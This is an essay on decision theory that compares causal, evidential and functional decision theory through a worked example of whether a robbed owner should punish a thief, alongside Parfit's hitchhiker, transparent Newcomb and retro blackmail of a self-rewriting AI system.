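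| | Had made no commitment | Carries out the commitment | Breaks the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest: the neighbour has helped | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Lane: the neighbour has stopped contributing | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| Theft: the thief has come | −1,000 | −1,100 | −1,000 |

A CDT agent compares carrying out the commitment with breaking it, and always breaks it. When the time comes to act, Gauthier's agent instead compares how well she can expect to do if she carries it out with how well she could have expected to do if she had never committed herself to anything. If carrying it out is at least as good, she must do so. Otherwise she may do whatever is now best for her.

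The farmer who has had help with his harvest ends up at +6 if he returns the help and would have been at 0 if he had never given his assurance, so he should return it. The farmer with the lane ends up at −20 if he carries out his threat and would have been at −10 if he had never made it, so he should repair the lane himself. The robbed owner should let the thief go for the same reason.

The difference arises because an assurance has to be kept after it has worked, whereas a threat has to be carried out after it has failed. The farmer has already received the help he wanted in return for his assurance. The owner's threat has protected her no better than making no threat would have, and punishing the thief would leave her even worse off.

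A commitment can bind someone even if it was not the best one available. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. The buyer should still pay if he would rather have it for $100 than not have it. But someone who rashly promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for a vital interview, may break his promise, because he would have done better to make no promise. In the toxin puzzle, Gauthier would drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. He thinks that someone who can reason this way can form the intention to drink and collect the money.

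Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion about threats. If a rational person knows that she would have no reason to carry out a threat, she can't sincerely make it. He admitted that this was somewhat embarrassing, since he had defended nuclear deterrence more than once.

Gauthier's 1984 theory already contained an answer to the new argument. The owner's threat was a good bet, and losing doesn't make it a bad one, so she should stand by it. Gauthier replied that when she made the threat, she believed it was her best course, but the theft has shown her that it did her no good. If she punishes the thief, she ignores what she has learned. The farmer whose neighbour has helped him learns no such thing, because everything has gone as he hoped.

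The new test also rules out some assurances that both sides would like. In another version of the harvest story, exchanging help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so he would like to promise his help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he won't keep it. His neighbour gets 10 if he helps and receives help in return, 0 if he helps and receives none, and 9 if he harvests alone. The neighbour therefore expects only 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping, which is less than 9, and refuses. Both farmers do worse than they would if the first could commit to helping even when he is unlucky.

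MacIntosh makes the same complaint about threats. In a case like Kavka's, an agent who follows the 1994 theory avoids having to carry out a disastrous threat, which she would probably never have had to do anyway, but she is left exposed to an attack that the threat would probably have prevented.

MacIntosh also doubts that the theory secures even ordinary assurances. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer best serves his aims by switching to a way of reasoning that lets him do nothing in return. The neighbour can foresee the switch and so won't help. Gauthier suggested in correspondence that a person who would switch back never had the most advantageous way of reasoning, because others could tell that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks her reasoning can become stable only if her aims change too.

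### A policy of making threats

Gauthier allowed some threats. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating on a particular occasion may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. But the firm can compare its position with what it would have expected if it had never had the policy, and it may still be much better off.

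This can restore the owner's reason to punish. Suppose that ten thieves consider robbing her, one after another. Each predicts her response from her character with 90% accuracy, and none hears how she treated the others. If she lets thefts go, she expects to lose 10 × 900 = 9,000. If she has a policy of punishing them, she expects one theft, which costs her 1,100 including the punishment. When that theft happens, carrying out the threat still leaves her 7,900 better off than she could have expected to be without the policy. So by Gauthier's test, she should punish.

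A CDT owner would let this theft go like any other, because no other thief will learn what she did. Gauthier's owner punishes because she is following a policy that has done her more good than harm. In the strict one-off case, with only one thief and a policy that covers nothing else, the policy has brought her no such benefit, so she too would let the theft go.

Parfit objected to counting past benefits in this way. In one of his examples, a man on a desert island has made himself disposed to ignore threats. This disposition once saved his life, so he has good reason to think it has made his life go better overall. A companion now threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude from the past benefit that the man should keep the coconut and die. He was attacking an earlier version of Gauthier's view, but the owner faces the same objection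 if her one theft comes at the very end, because letting the tenth thief go will not bring back the nine who stayed away.

Parfit granted that loyalty to a commitment has some appeal when the commitment is a promise, but saw very little when it is a threat. Much of the force of his example comes from the size of the loss. It is easier to believe that the owner should spend 100 on a policy that has saved her thousands than that a man should die for a coconut. But if past benefits give no reason to accept a large loss, it isn't obvious why they would give a reason to accept a small one.

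Gauthier's own limit depends on size. He called a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the person who made it, and he argued that no rational policy could include one. Suppose that the thieves predict the owner with accuracy r = 0.999, but punishing a theft now costs her 100,000. Her expected loss in each encounter is:

- if she would punish: 0.001 × (1,000 + 100,000) = 101
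- if she would let it go: 0.999 × 1,000 = 999

Beforehand, the threat looks like an excellent bet, because over ten encounters there is only about a 1 per cent chance that she ever has to carry it out. But if she does, she loses 101,000, whereas she would have lost only 10,000 from ten unpunished thefts. She would have been better off with no policy, so Gauthier's test doesn't require her to carry out the threat. She can work this out in advance, so she can't sincerely make the threat and doesn't get the protection it would have given her.

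The same threat could be part of a rational policy covering 102 or more encounters, because without the policy she could have expected to lose more to theft than she would lose by carrying out the threat once. But no number of successes could make up for a nuclear exchange that destroyed the threatener's own country, and Gauthier concluded that rational deterrence has limits he had missed in 1984.

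A contract would remove this limit. If the owner could bind her lawyer to spend the 100,000, a CDT agent who cared only about expected money would sign, because 101 is less than 999. MacIntosh observes that Gauthier's principles allow this too. If a machine forces a person to retaliate, she isn't choosing to retaliate, so only the decision to switch the machine on has to be rational. Gauthier must therefore accept that it can be rational to build a doomsday machine even if it is irrational to intend the same retaliation oneself. MacIntosh uses this to defend his own proposal, since a change of preferences also settles in advance what the agent will do.

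### Predictions made before the commitment

A computer program might rewrite the rule that governs its choices, which would bind it more thoroughly than any contract could. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) examines what a CDT agent would turn itself into if it could do this, and finds that the agent would fix only part of the problem.

The first illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of it. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If the agent can rewrite itself before anybody copies it, CDT favours doing so, because the change will carry over to the copy and both will cooperate. If its first opportunity comes after the copying, it doesn't rewrite itself, because that would have no causal effect on the copy, even though the copy is reasoning the same way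 and will reach the same decision.

A CDT agent that rewrites itself will generally go on to follow the policy that was best to commit to at the time of the rewrite. This helps it with predictors who study it after the rewrite, but not with those who rely on what it was like before.

Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this in a case they call retro blackmail. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher who is very good at predicting such systems has obtained a copy of its original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system at least $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million to deactivate it. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he obtains the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.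 The researcher takes this into account in his prediction.

If the virus is already out, refusing costs the system at least $50 million more than paying, just as punishing a theft costs the owner another 100. But if the system were going to refuse, the researcher would foresee this and never release the virus. The system would therefore do best to rewrite itself so that it refuses, though refusing would not deter a blackmailer who acts the same way whatever he expects his victim to do.

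A CDT system declines the rewrite. The researcher bases his prediction on the old code, so nothing the system does now can causally affect it. If he is going to predict refusal, the rewrite is unnecessary, and if he is going to predict payment, the rewrite will only make the system refuse when paying would be cheaper. So the system keeps its old rule, the researcher predicts this, and it loses $100 million. Depending on how one draws the causal diagram, the system might even be certain that the virus is coming. It would then pay up to $49 million to avoid being rewritten, because it expects the rewrite to cost it $50 million.

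The owner can get into the same position without any computers. Suppose the thief uses a detailed account of her character, written last year by a former friend, to predict everything she will do, including whether she will sign the contract with her lawyer. She can sign it today, before the thief has decided. If she reasons causally, she treats the account and whatever he will conclude from it as fixed, so signing can only add to her expected loss and she doesn't sign. The thief predicts this from the account and robs her.

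She could have avoided this by signing before her friend wrote the account. A program can't do the same if the predictor has its original code, because that code exists before the program makes its first choice. But a programmer who follows CDT and foresees retro blackmail has a causal reason to build a system that refuses to pay, because the code they write will affect what the researcher later reads.

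Soares and Fallenstein also considered a version of CDT that, like an updateless agent, chooses a whole policy without first taking account of what it has observed. This version still pays in retro blackmail if it evaluates policies only by their causal effects. To accept the rewrite, the system would have to recognise that the researcher's model of it is working through the same decision, and that the model will accept the rewrite if and only if the system does.

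## How a choice can count for an earlier prediction

In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. When she chooses, she takes into account that someone else may have computed the same function, or a good model of it, before her.

### Calculators and twins

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one shows 7,336, the other almost certainly does too, even if they have different designs and no signal passes between them. Both displays subjunctively depend on the same function, because both calculators compute it. The possibility that a cosmic ray could cause an error in one of them weakens this connection but doesn't remove it.

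The agreement between calculators on Earth doesn't depend on their shared history, since a calculator built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves would also show 7,336. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what her calculator shows, her note depends on the sum both causally and subjunctively. Coincidental similarities don't count as subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if she had bought a green one.

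The relation can also hold between people. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the figures from Newcomb's problem, and David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A CDT agent defects because she gains an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they get $1,000 each. An FDT agent considers which choice their shared reasoning should lead to. She cooperates, because she gets $1,000,000 if it leads them both to cooperate and only $1,000 if it leads them both to defect. An EDT agent also cooperates, because her cooperation would be evidence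 that her twin cooperates too.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) require only that the twin run a close approximation of the agent's algorithm. A predictor with a good enough model of the agent can take the twin's place. When the thief imagines the owner deciding whether to punish him, the imagined owner is in effect the real owner's twin.

### A correlation that FDT ignores

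EDT and FDT agents both cooperate with the twin, but they disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In this hypothetical, smoking is harmless. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them fatal lung cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

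Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. For an EDT agent, refraining is then worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, the same values as taking one box and two boxes in Newcomb's problem, so she refrains. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because both hold the probability of the lesion fixed when they compare the two acts, and smoking then adds $1,000.

The lesion, like the gene in Nozick's case of the uncertain father, contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so an FDT agent treats it differently from Newcomb's predictor.

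Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by imagining two contracts, one that binds a CDT agent to take only one box and takes effect before the prediction, and another that binds her not to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would sign the first and refuse the second, since only the first improves her chance of getting a million. So the two problems differ even by causal standards. But the contracts show this only for an agent who can act before the prediction, and a causal theorist can accept the difference and still take both boxes afterwards.

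The smoking lesion is a flawed example. It requires the agent to be unsure of her own desires, and if everyone in her population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be a sign of anything. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

In a simpler case, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she will then need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had hit her, so if she follows EDT she takes the $1, and her strange belief about herself remains true. CDT and FDT agents take the $100.

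### What each theory intervenes on

Yudkowsky and Soares write the FDT rule with the same do-operator as the CDT rule:

- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's beliefs, G for her diagram of what depends on what, and x for what she has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in her model of the world that stands for the output of her own decision procedure given those inputs. The procedure can use a model that mentions the procedure itself without harmful circularity, because the agent can have a variable for the output before she knows its value, just as she can write "the sum of 6,288 and 1,048" before adding them.

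A CDT agent intervenes on her physical act and recalculates only what the act would cause. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision procedure and recalculates everything that depends on it, including her act and any accurate prediction of that act. In the owner's diagram, one arrow runs from this output to her response and another to the thief's prediction. The two theories also treat observations differently, which matters once the owner has seen the theft.

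Causal theorists object that whatever the thief predicted, the victim does at least as well by not punishing the theft. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this dominance argument changes her response while holding fixed an accurate prediction of it. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 while 6,288 + 1,048 is still 7,336. On their account, every method of comparing acts has its own version of dominance, so the causal version can't serve as a neutral test. That seems right, but the FDT version isn't neutral either.

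### The sealed order

CDT differs from the other two theories on what the owner who writes to her lawyer from abroad should choose. The thief has already made his prediction, and she doesn't yet know whether he stole. She seals an order for the lawyer either to punish any theft or to spare any thief.

If she follows CDT, she orders leniency, as before, because she holds the probability of a theft fixed.

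If she follows FDT, she lets the probability of a theft vary with the order. When her reasoning leads her to punish, the thief steals only if he has misjudged her, which has probability 1 − r. When it leads her to spare, he steals if he has judged her correctly, which has probability r. So she compares:

- punish: −1,100 × (1 − r)
- spare: −1,000 × r

At r = 0.9, these come to −110 and −900, so she orders punishment. An EDT owner gets the same figures, but she treats 1 − r and r as the conditional probabilities of a theft given each order. She finds that an order to punish would be evidence of a much better outcome.

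The accuracy needed is surprisingly low. Let L be the loss from a theft and C the cost of punishing it. She should punish when

(L + C)(1 − r) < Lr

which rearranges to

r > (L + C) / (2L + C)

With L = 1,000 and C = 100, the threshold is 1,100 / 2,100, or about 0.524. Suppose the thief has a one in 21 chance of reading the owner's mind perfectly and otherwise guesses by tossing a coin. His accuracy then equals the threshold.

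A more expensive punishment requires a better predictor:

| Cost of punishing a theft of 1,000 | Accuracy above which an FDT owner punishes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.524 |
| 500 | 0.600 |
| 1,000 | 0.667 |
| 3,000 | 0.800 |
| 8,000 | 0.900 |
| 100,000 | 0.990 |

The formula assumes that the thief is equally good at recognising owners who would punish and owners who would spare him, and that nothing else affects whether he comes. Without those assumptions, the owner needs only two numbers, the probability of a theft if she would punish and the probability if she would spare. Punishing is better when the first is less than L / (L + C) times the second, which here means more than one eleventh lower. If being someone who punishes lowers the chance of a theft from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, she should punish, since she expects to lose 88 with an order to punish and 100 with an order to spare. If it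 lowers the chance only to 9.5 per cent, she expects to lose 104.50 with an order to punish, so she should spare.

When the thief predicts well, owners who order punishment end up much better off on average than owners who order leniency. Yudkowsky and Soares regard such results as the main reason to prefer FDT. But the comparison depends on how theories are scored. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes a formal score based on how a population would fare if education or policy, for example, made everyone in it follow the theory. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this score is a new one, personal decision theory, in which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. A causal theorist would agree that owners do better if their education has made them punishers before any thief predicts their choice. An owner whose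 thief has already decided could also agree and still ask whether she has any reason to order punishment now.

### What makes the dependence real

The calculation takes r as given. An EDT owner can count any correlation between her choice and the thief's prediction that remains after she accounts for what she knows about herself, while an FDT owner can count only the part of the thief's accuracy that comes from his tracking her reasoning.

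The prediction depends most clearly on the owner's choice when the thief simulates her. If he runs a faithful copy of her mind, the copy works through her decision and he acts on the result. If the owner is a computer program, having its source code can be just as good. The thief can run the code, or may be able to prove what it will return without running it.

The thief might also do the owner's reasoning himself, as he does when he solves the theft game by backward induction. They then agree because they are solving the same problem, like the human and alien calculators.

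A thief can also predict well without modeling the owner's reasoning. Suppose he has noticed that people on the north side of town nearly always prosecute and people on the south side rarely do, so he robs only on the south side. His predictions could be very accurate. But if the owner lives on the south side, he would have come whatever she decided, so if she follows FDT she spares him. An EDT owner who didn't know what the thief based his predictions on might still order punishment, because punishing would be evidence that she lived among prosecutors. EDT and FDT disagree here even though neither owner has seen a theft.

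Ordinary judgement of character lies between these cases. A former friend who knows how the owner thinks through a grievance has a rough model of her deliberation. Somebody who knows only that she shouted at a waiter might guess from her temper what she will do, without imagining any deliberation. Most predictions of people probably combine the two approaches.

An owner who would punish only because of an acausal argument faces a further difficulty. Suppose her friends have known her for years as someone who lets things go, but last week she read about FDT and found it convincing. A thief who relies on her reputation will expect her to spare him, because his model of her doesn't include the new reasoning that led her to favor punishing. His accuracy across all owners may be 0.9, but it is much lower for her, and she has good reason to know that.

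Most burglars know far less than this. They may have a rough idea of how often householders pursue thieves, but that estimate would be the same whoever lived in the house. For an owner's decision to matter acausally, enough owners would have to reason as she does for their shared conclusion to lower the chance of a theft by more than one eleventh. Few real owners seal orders on the basis of FDT, so this condition is hard to meet.

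### Neal's case for taking both boxes

The statistician Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that realistic predictions never justify an acausal choice. He thinks the debate over Newcomb's problem has lasted so long because philosophers leave the predictor mysterious, so he describes one that could exist today. It sorts people into categories by characteristics such as height, birthplace, brain volume and whether they have studied philosophy, and finds out how often people in each category take one box.

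Such a predictor could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80 per cent of people belong to a category in which only 5 per cent take one box. In the other category, 55 per cent do. The predictor always forecasts one box for the smaller category, and forecasts it for 13.9 per cent of the larger one, chosen at random. The forecasts are 77 per cent accurate both for people who take one box and for people who take two. EDT requires an accuracy of only a little over 50 per cent.

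For the puzzle to arise, players must also think that the predictor's general accuracy applies to them. A player who knows her category and how the predictor treats it already knows how likely the million is, so she learns nothing more about it from her choice. Private knowledge can have a similar effect, for instance if she thinks of an unusual argument that she doubts the predictor could have anticipated. Neal shows that the problem doesn't arise with some kinds of ignorance, such as when a player doesn't know her own category.

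Neal then argues that the player should take both boxes. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, whose descendants differ in their churches, their food and the books they have read. A predictor who uses some of these differences is right 80 per cent of the time. Neal thinks that a player who knew exactly how her background was connected to the prediction would clearly do best to take both boxes. This would be true whatever the connection is, so she should take both even without knowing it.

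He supports this with an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. If most of the population would take one box, everyone finds the million, and otherwise nobody does. Players who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. An EDT player may still take one box, because her choice is evidence of what the majority would do.

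The argument also applies to theft. Suppose a gang samples the owners in a town and robs every house if most of those sampled would spare a thief, or no house if most would punish one. An owner who has ordered punishment ends up 100 worse off than a neighbour who hasn't if the gang comes, and no better off if it stays away. If she follows EDT and thinks she is typical, she may still order punishment. Neal's reasoning seems persuasive here, and an FDT owner would agree with it unless she thought that many of the others used a decision procedure close to her own.

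Ahmed disputes the inference from a player who knows the connection to one who doesn't. He argues that they face different problems, because the choice of the player who doesn't know is still evidence about the box. Assuming this evidence is irrelevant would, he says, beg the question against EDT. Neal answers with a version of the smoking lesion in which the lesion affects people's decision rule but not their desires. An EDT agent would pay a small sum to learn whether she had the lesion, and would then smoke either way. Neal finds this clearly irrational, since she could have smoked without paying.

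Accuracy close to 100 per cent is another matter. Neal thinks that a predictor could achieve it only by simulating the player's thoughts in detail, and that the simulation would be conscious. A player would then be unable to tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. At even odds, and if she cares about the real player's winnings, taking one box is better by

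0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

This is a causal calculation, so a CDT agent takes one box as well.

A CDT owner could order punishment for the same reason. Suppose the thief simulates her and stays away if the simulated owner orders punishment. If she is the real owner, ordering punishment costs at most 100. If she is the simulation, it saves the real owner at least 1,000. If she thinks the two are equally likely, ordering punishment is better in expectation by at least 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 450.

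This works only if the simulated owner cares about the real one. If she cares only about herself, she has nothing to gain, because the thief will switch her off whatever she decides. Neal accepts that CDT then gives its usual answer. He doubts that such selfishness is coherent, since the simulated owner is almost identical to the real one and can't be sure that she isn't the real one.

Neal and defenders of FDT disagree less than their theories suggest. They agree about predictions based on crude categories such as height or brain volume, because these contain no model of the player's reasoning. They also agree about faithful conscious simulations, though for different reasons. They disagree about a predictor who models the player's reasoning, perhaps with notes on paper, without creating anyone who might be the player. Neal says he would treat even a detailed simulation like a set of categories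 if it were not conscious. An FDT agent does not care whether the model is conscious, as long as it reaches the answer she would reach.

### Copies that choose together

The strongest argument on the acausal side uses two exact copies of a deterministic computer program that cares only about its own money. The copies are far apart and receive identical inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand for itself. Unless one malfunctions, they will make the same choice.

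Defenders of acausal control point out that the two copies always act alike. If one writes a word on the wall of its virtual room, the same word appears on the other's wall. Neither can act differently from the other, even for a large reward, because whatever one tries, the other tries too. A copy that reasons "whatever the other does, I gain by defecting" is comparing four outcomes when only two can happen. Cooperating gets it a million dollars and defecting gets it a thousand.

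Neal's simulation argument doesn't help a CDT agent here, because each copy cares only about its own money, and being unsure which copy it is gives it no causal reason to send the other a million. Neal discusses a prisoner's dilemma between two embezzlers and concludes that both should defect, but neither knows much about how the other decides. He also notes that a predictor could copy an AI system exactly, but sets that case aside because the standard Newcomb's problem is about human beings. Exact copies therefore remain the hardest case for someone who wants CDT to be right everywhere.

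This argument also bears on the CDT owner's calculation. She can foresee that she will order leniency, so at r = 0.9 she puts the probability of a theft at 0.9 and values an order to punish at −0.9 × 1,100 = −990. Yet owners who order punishment lose only 110 on average. Critics of CDT find it odd to base the choice on a loss that no owner who orders punishment should expect. A causal theorist can reply that she wants to know how she would do if she switched orders while the thief's decision stayed the same, and −990 is the correct value for that.

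One can also explain all the correlations without supposing that a choice influences the past. The owner's upbringing shaped her character, which led to both the thief's prediction and her order. This explanation works well for an onlooker, but it is less useful to the owner, who has to compare two orders without yet knowing which one her upbringing will lead to. When she imagines giving the other order, she can imagine the thief's prediction either changing with it or staying the same, and the causal explanation alone doesn't settle which.

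The case for control weakens as the copies become less alike. Two identical programs would still match if they chose by a silly rule, such as counting the letters in a sentence. Two similar people using that rule would soon diverge, though they might still agree when they thought seriously about real money. The correlation relevant to the decision is the one that holds under the incentives they actually face. The thief and the owner are much less alike than two copies of a program, so the argument shows that acausal dependence is possible, but not that the thief's hunch about the owner is an example of it.

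### Reasoning about an impossible output

To use the FDT rule, an agent needs a diagram of what depends on the output of her procedure. Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent method for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* similarly describes the task as working out which processes subjunctively depend on which others.

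The trouble arises because a fixed procedure with fixed inputs can return only one output. Suppose the owner's procedure returns "punish". To evaluate sparing the thief, she has to consider what would happen if it returned "spare", which is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 equaling 7,335. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible, and this kind is also known as a logical counterfactual. Classical logic doesn't help her, because anything follows from a contradiction. It makes both "if the procedure returned 'spare', the thief would have come" and "if the procedure returned 'spare', the thief would have stayed away" true.

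She might try to avoid the impossibility by asking what would happen if she used a different procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares show that this leads her back to the same impossible supposition. The thief modelled the procedure she actually has, so to keep his prediction in line with her choice, she must imagine that he predicted as if her actual procedure behaved like the other one.

Soares and Fallenstein discuss two attempts to make such reasoning precise. One uses graphical models, which resembles the FDT formula and needs someone to supply the right diagram. The other uses proof search. In a simple version, the agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if I choose this act, I get this much" and picks the act with the best proven result.

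Proof search can go wrong even in a choice between $5 and $10. Suppose the agent finds a proof that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It therefore takes the $5. Because it doesn't take the $10, the "if" clause of the statement it proved is false, which makes the whole statement true in classical logic. The agent has made no logical error, but it gets $5 less than it could have.

The difficulty remains when the agent uses probabilities. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. An agent could use one to estimate how well it would do given each choice. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds no guarantee that such an agent, facing the choice between 5 and 10, will learn to take the 10. The agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take, so a bad estimate of the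 10's value can go uncorrected indefinitely.

An agent can test its estimates by occasionally choosing at random, but this can mislead it when someone is predicting its choices. Suppose the owner normally spares thieves but occasionally punishes one because of a die roll. The thief can't foresee the roll, so he keeps robbing her, and she concludes that punishing costs 100 and prevents nothing. She has learned what happens when she punishes unpredictably, but very little about what would happen if she had a settled policy of punishing that the thief could foresee.

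Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical gap more than a philosophical objection. Mathematicians can explore what would follow from a conjecture before they know whether it is true, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. An FDT agent needs this skill only to judge how other people's predictions of her would change if her decision were different, and people already make such judgments fairly well without a theory.

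That defence works for the sealed order when the thief has a detailed simulation of the owner, because his prediction then clearly depends on her reasoning. It helps much less when he has heard two stories about her and made a guess. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a complete version of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and an account of when two algorithms are similar enough. Until both exist, two FDT owners with the same evidence about the same thief might disagree about how far his guess tracks their reasoning. An owner who puts r at 0.9 will order punishment, and one who puts it at 0.5 will spare him.

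## Why the punisher must set aside having seen the offence

An owner who seals an order from abroad doesn't yet know whether the thief has come. In the one-off theft case, she knows he has. If she follows evidential decision theory (EDT), she then compares −1,100 for punishing him with −1,000 for sparing him, and spares a thief whom she would have ordered her lawyer to punish. Her choice changes because it was evidence about whether he had come only while she was unsure.

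The owner would also spare the thief if she accepted functional decision theory's (FDT's) account of subjunctive dependence but still updated on what she saw. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, call such a theory updateful FDT. An owner who follows it agrees that the thief's prediction depended on her reasoning. But she has already ruled out every scenario in which he stayed away, so this dependence gives her no reason to punish him.

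To reach the opposite verdict, the owner has to be updateless. She follows the policy that looks best from a standpoint where the theft is still uncertain, even though she now knows it has happened.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A story by Derek Parfit makes this way of choosing look sensible. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

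Once she reaches the city, an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) keeps her money, because paying would gain her nothing. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also keeps hers, because she already knows she is safe and learning that she had paid would only be bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there.

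Suppose the driver is equally good at recognising people who would pay and people who wouldn't. Seen from the desert, the two policies are worth:

- pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- keep the money: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

An FDT agent pays. Many people agree that she should, although some may be thinking of honesty or gratitude rather than her own interests.

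### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem removes the moral overtones. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box only if it expected the player to leave the $1,000 in the small box after seeing both boxes full. The player sees that both are full, and most people think she should take everything.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as the hitchhiker's. In each case, a predictor provides something worth a million only to people who will give up a thousand after receiving it. They suspect that people judge the cases differently because death in the desert is more vivid in one story and the abandoned money in the other, or because cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. That is a good reason to distrust at least one of the two intuitions, but it doesn't show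 which one is wrong.

CDT and EDT players compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. An FDT player instead treats "what I do on seeing a full box" and "what I do on seeing an empty box" as two outputs of her decision procedure. When she sees the million, she learns which output she is now choosing, but she doesn't use this to rule out an empty box.

Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she found the large one empty. If her output for a full box is to leave the thousand, the predictor foresees this with probability 0.99 and she gets the million. Otherwise the box is empty, and she gets $1,000 if she takes both. Her expected winnings are

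0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10q

If her output for a full box is to take both, the predictor fills the box only by mistake, and she expects

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990q

Leaving the thousand beside a full box is better whatever q is. She has no reason to leave $1,000 beside an empty box, so q is 1, and the expected totals are $990,010 if she leaves the thousand beside a full box and $11,000 if she takes it.

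Even though she can see that the box is full, when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which it was probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares treat such imagined situations as tools for comparing outputs, not as beliefs, so she is still as certain as anyone else that the million is there.

They also argue that an agent shouldn't expect to suffer from learning something true, since she could always disregard it. An EDT player would pay for a blindfold before seeing the boxes, because without one she will take both, which is evidence that the large box will be empty. An EDT owner faces the same problem with thefts. If she seals an order before looking, she orders punishment and expects to lose 110 at r = 0.9. If she looks first, she will spare any thief and expects to lose 900. She would therefore pay up to 790 to avoid learning whether she has been robbed before she seals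 the order. An FDT owner gains nothing from a blindfold, because she gives the same order whether or not she looks first.

### From paying to punishing

The parts of the three problems correspond as follows.

| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb | One-off theft case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who predicts | The driver | The predictor | The thief |
| Benefit of a favourable prediction | A lift, worth 1,000,000 | A full box, worth 1,000,000 | An untouched house, worth 1,000 |
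| What the agent must be willing to do | Pay 1,000 | Leave 1,000 behind | Spend 100 on punishing |
| When she has to do it | After getting the lift | After seeing the full box | After finding the theft |
| If she does it, the prediction was | Right | Wrong only if it had left the box empty, so right | Wrong |

The last row matters most. The hitchhiker pays for something she has received, whereas the owner punishes after the thief has misjudged her and her willingness to punish has failed to protect her. If predictions are 99 per cent accurate, a hitchhiker who would pay does so 99 times in 100, but an owner who would punish does so only once in 100. With a perfect predictor, the hitchhiker always pays and the owner never punishes.

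In 1984 Gauthier defended carrying out a threat that was worth making, but he later decided that this difference releases the owner from having to do so. It doesn't matter to an updateless agent, because she adds up the gains and losses of each policy across all the ways things might go, and a loss counts the same whether it comes after a success or a failure.

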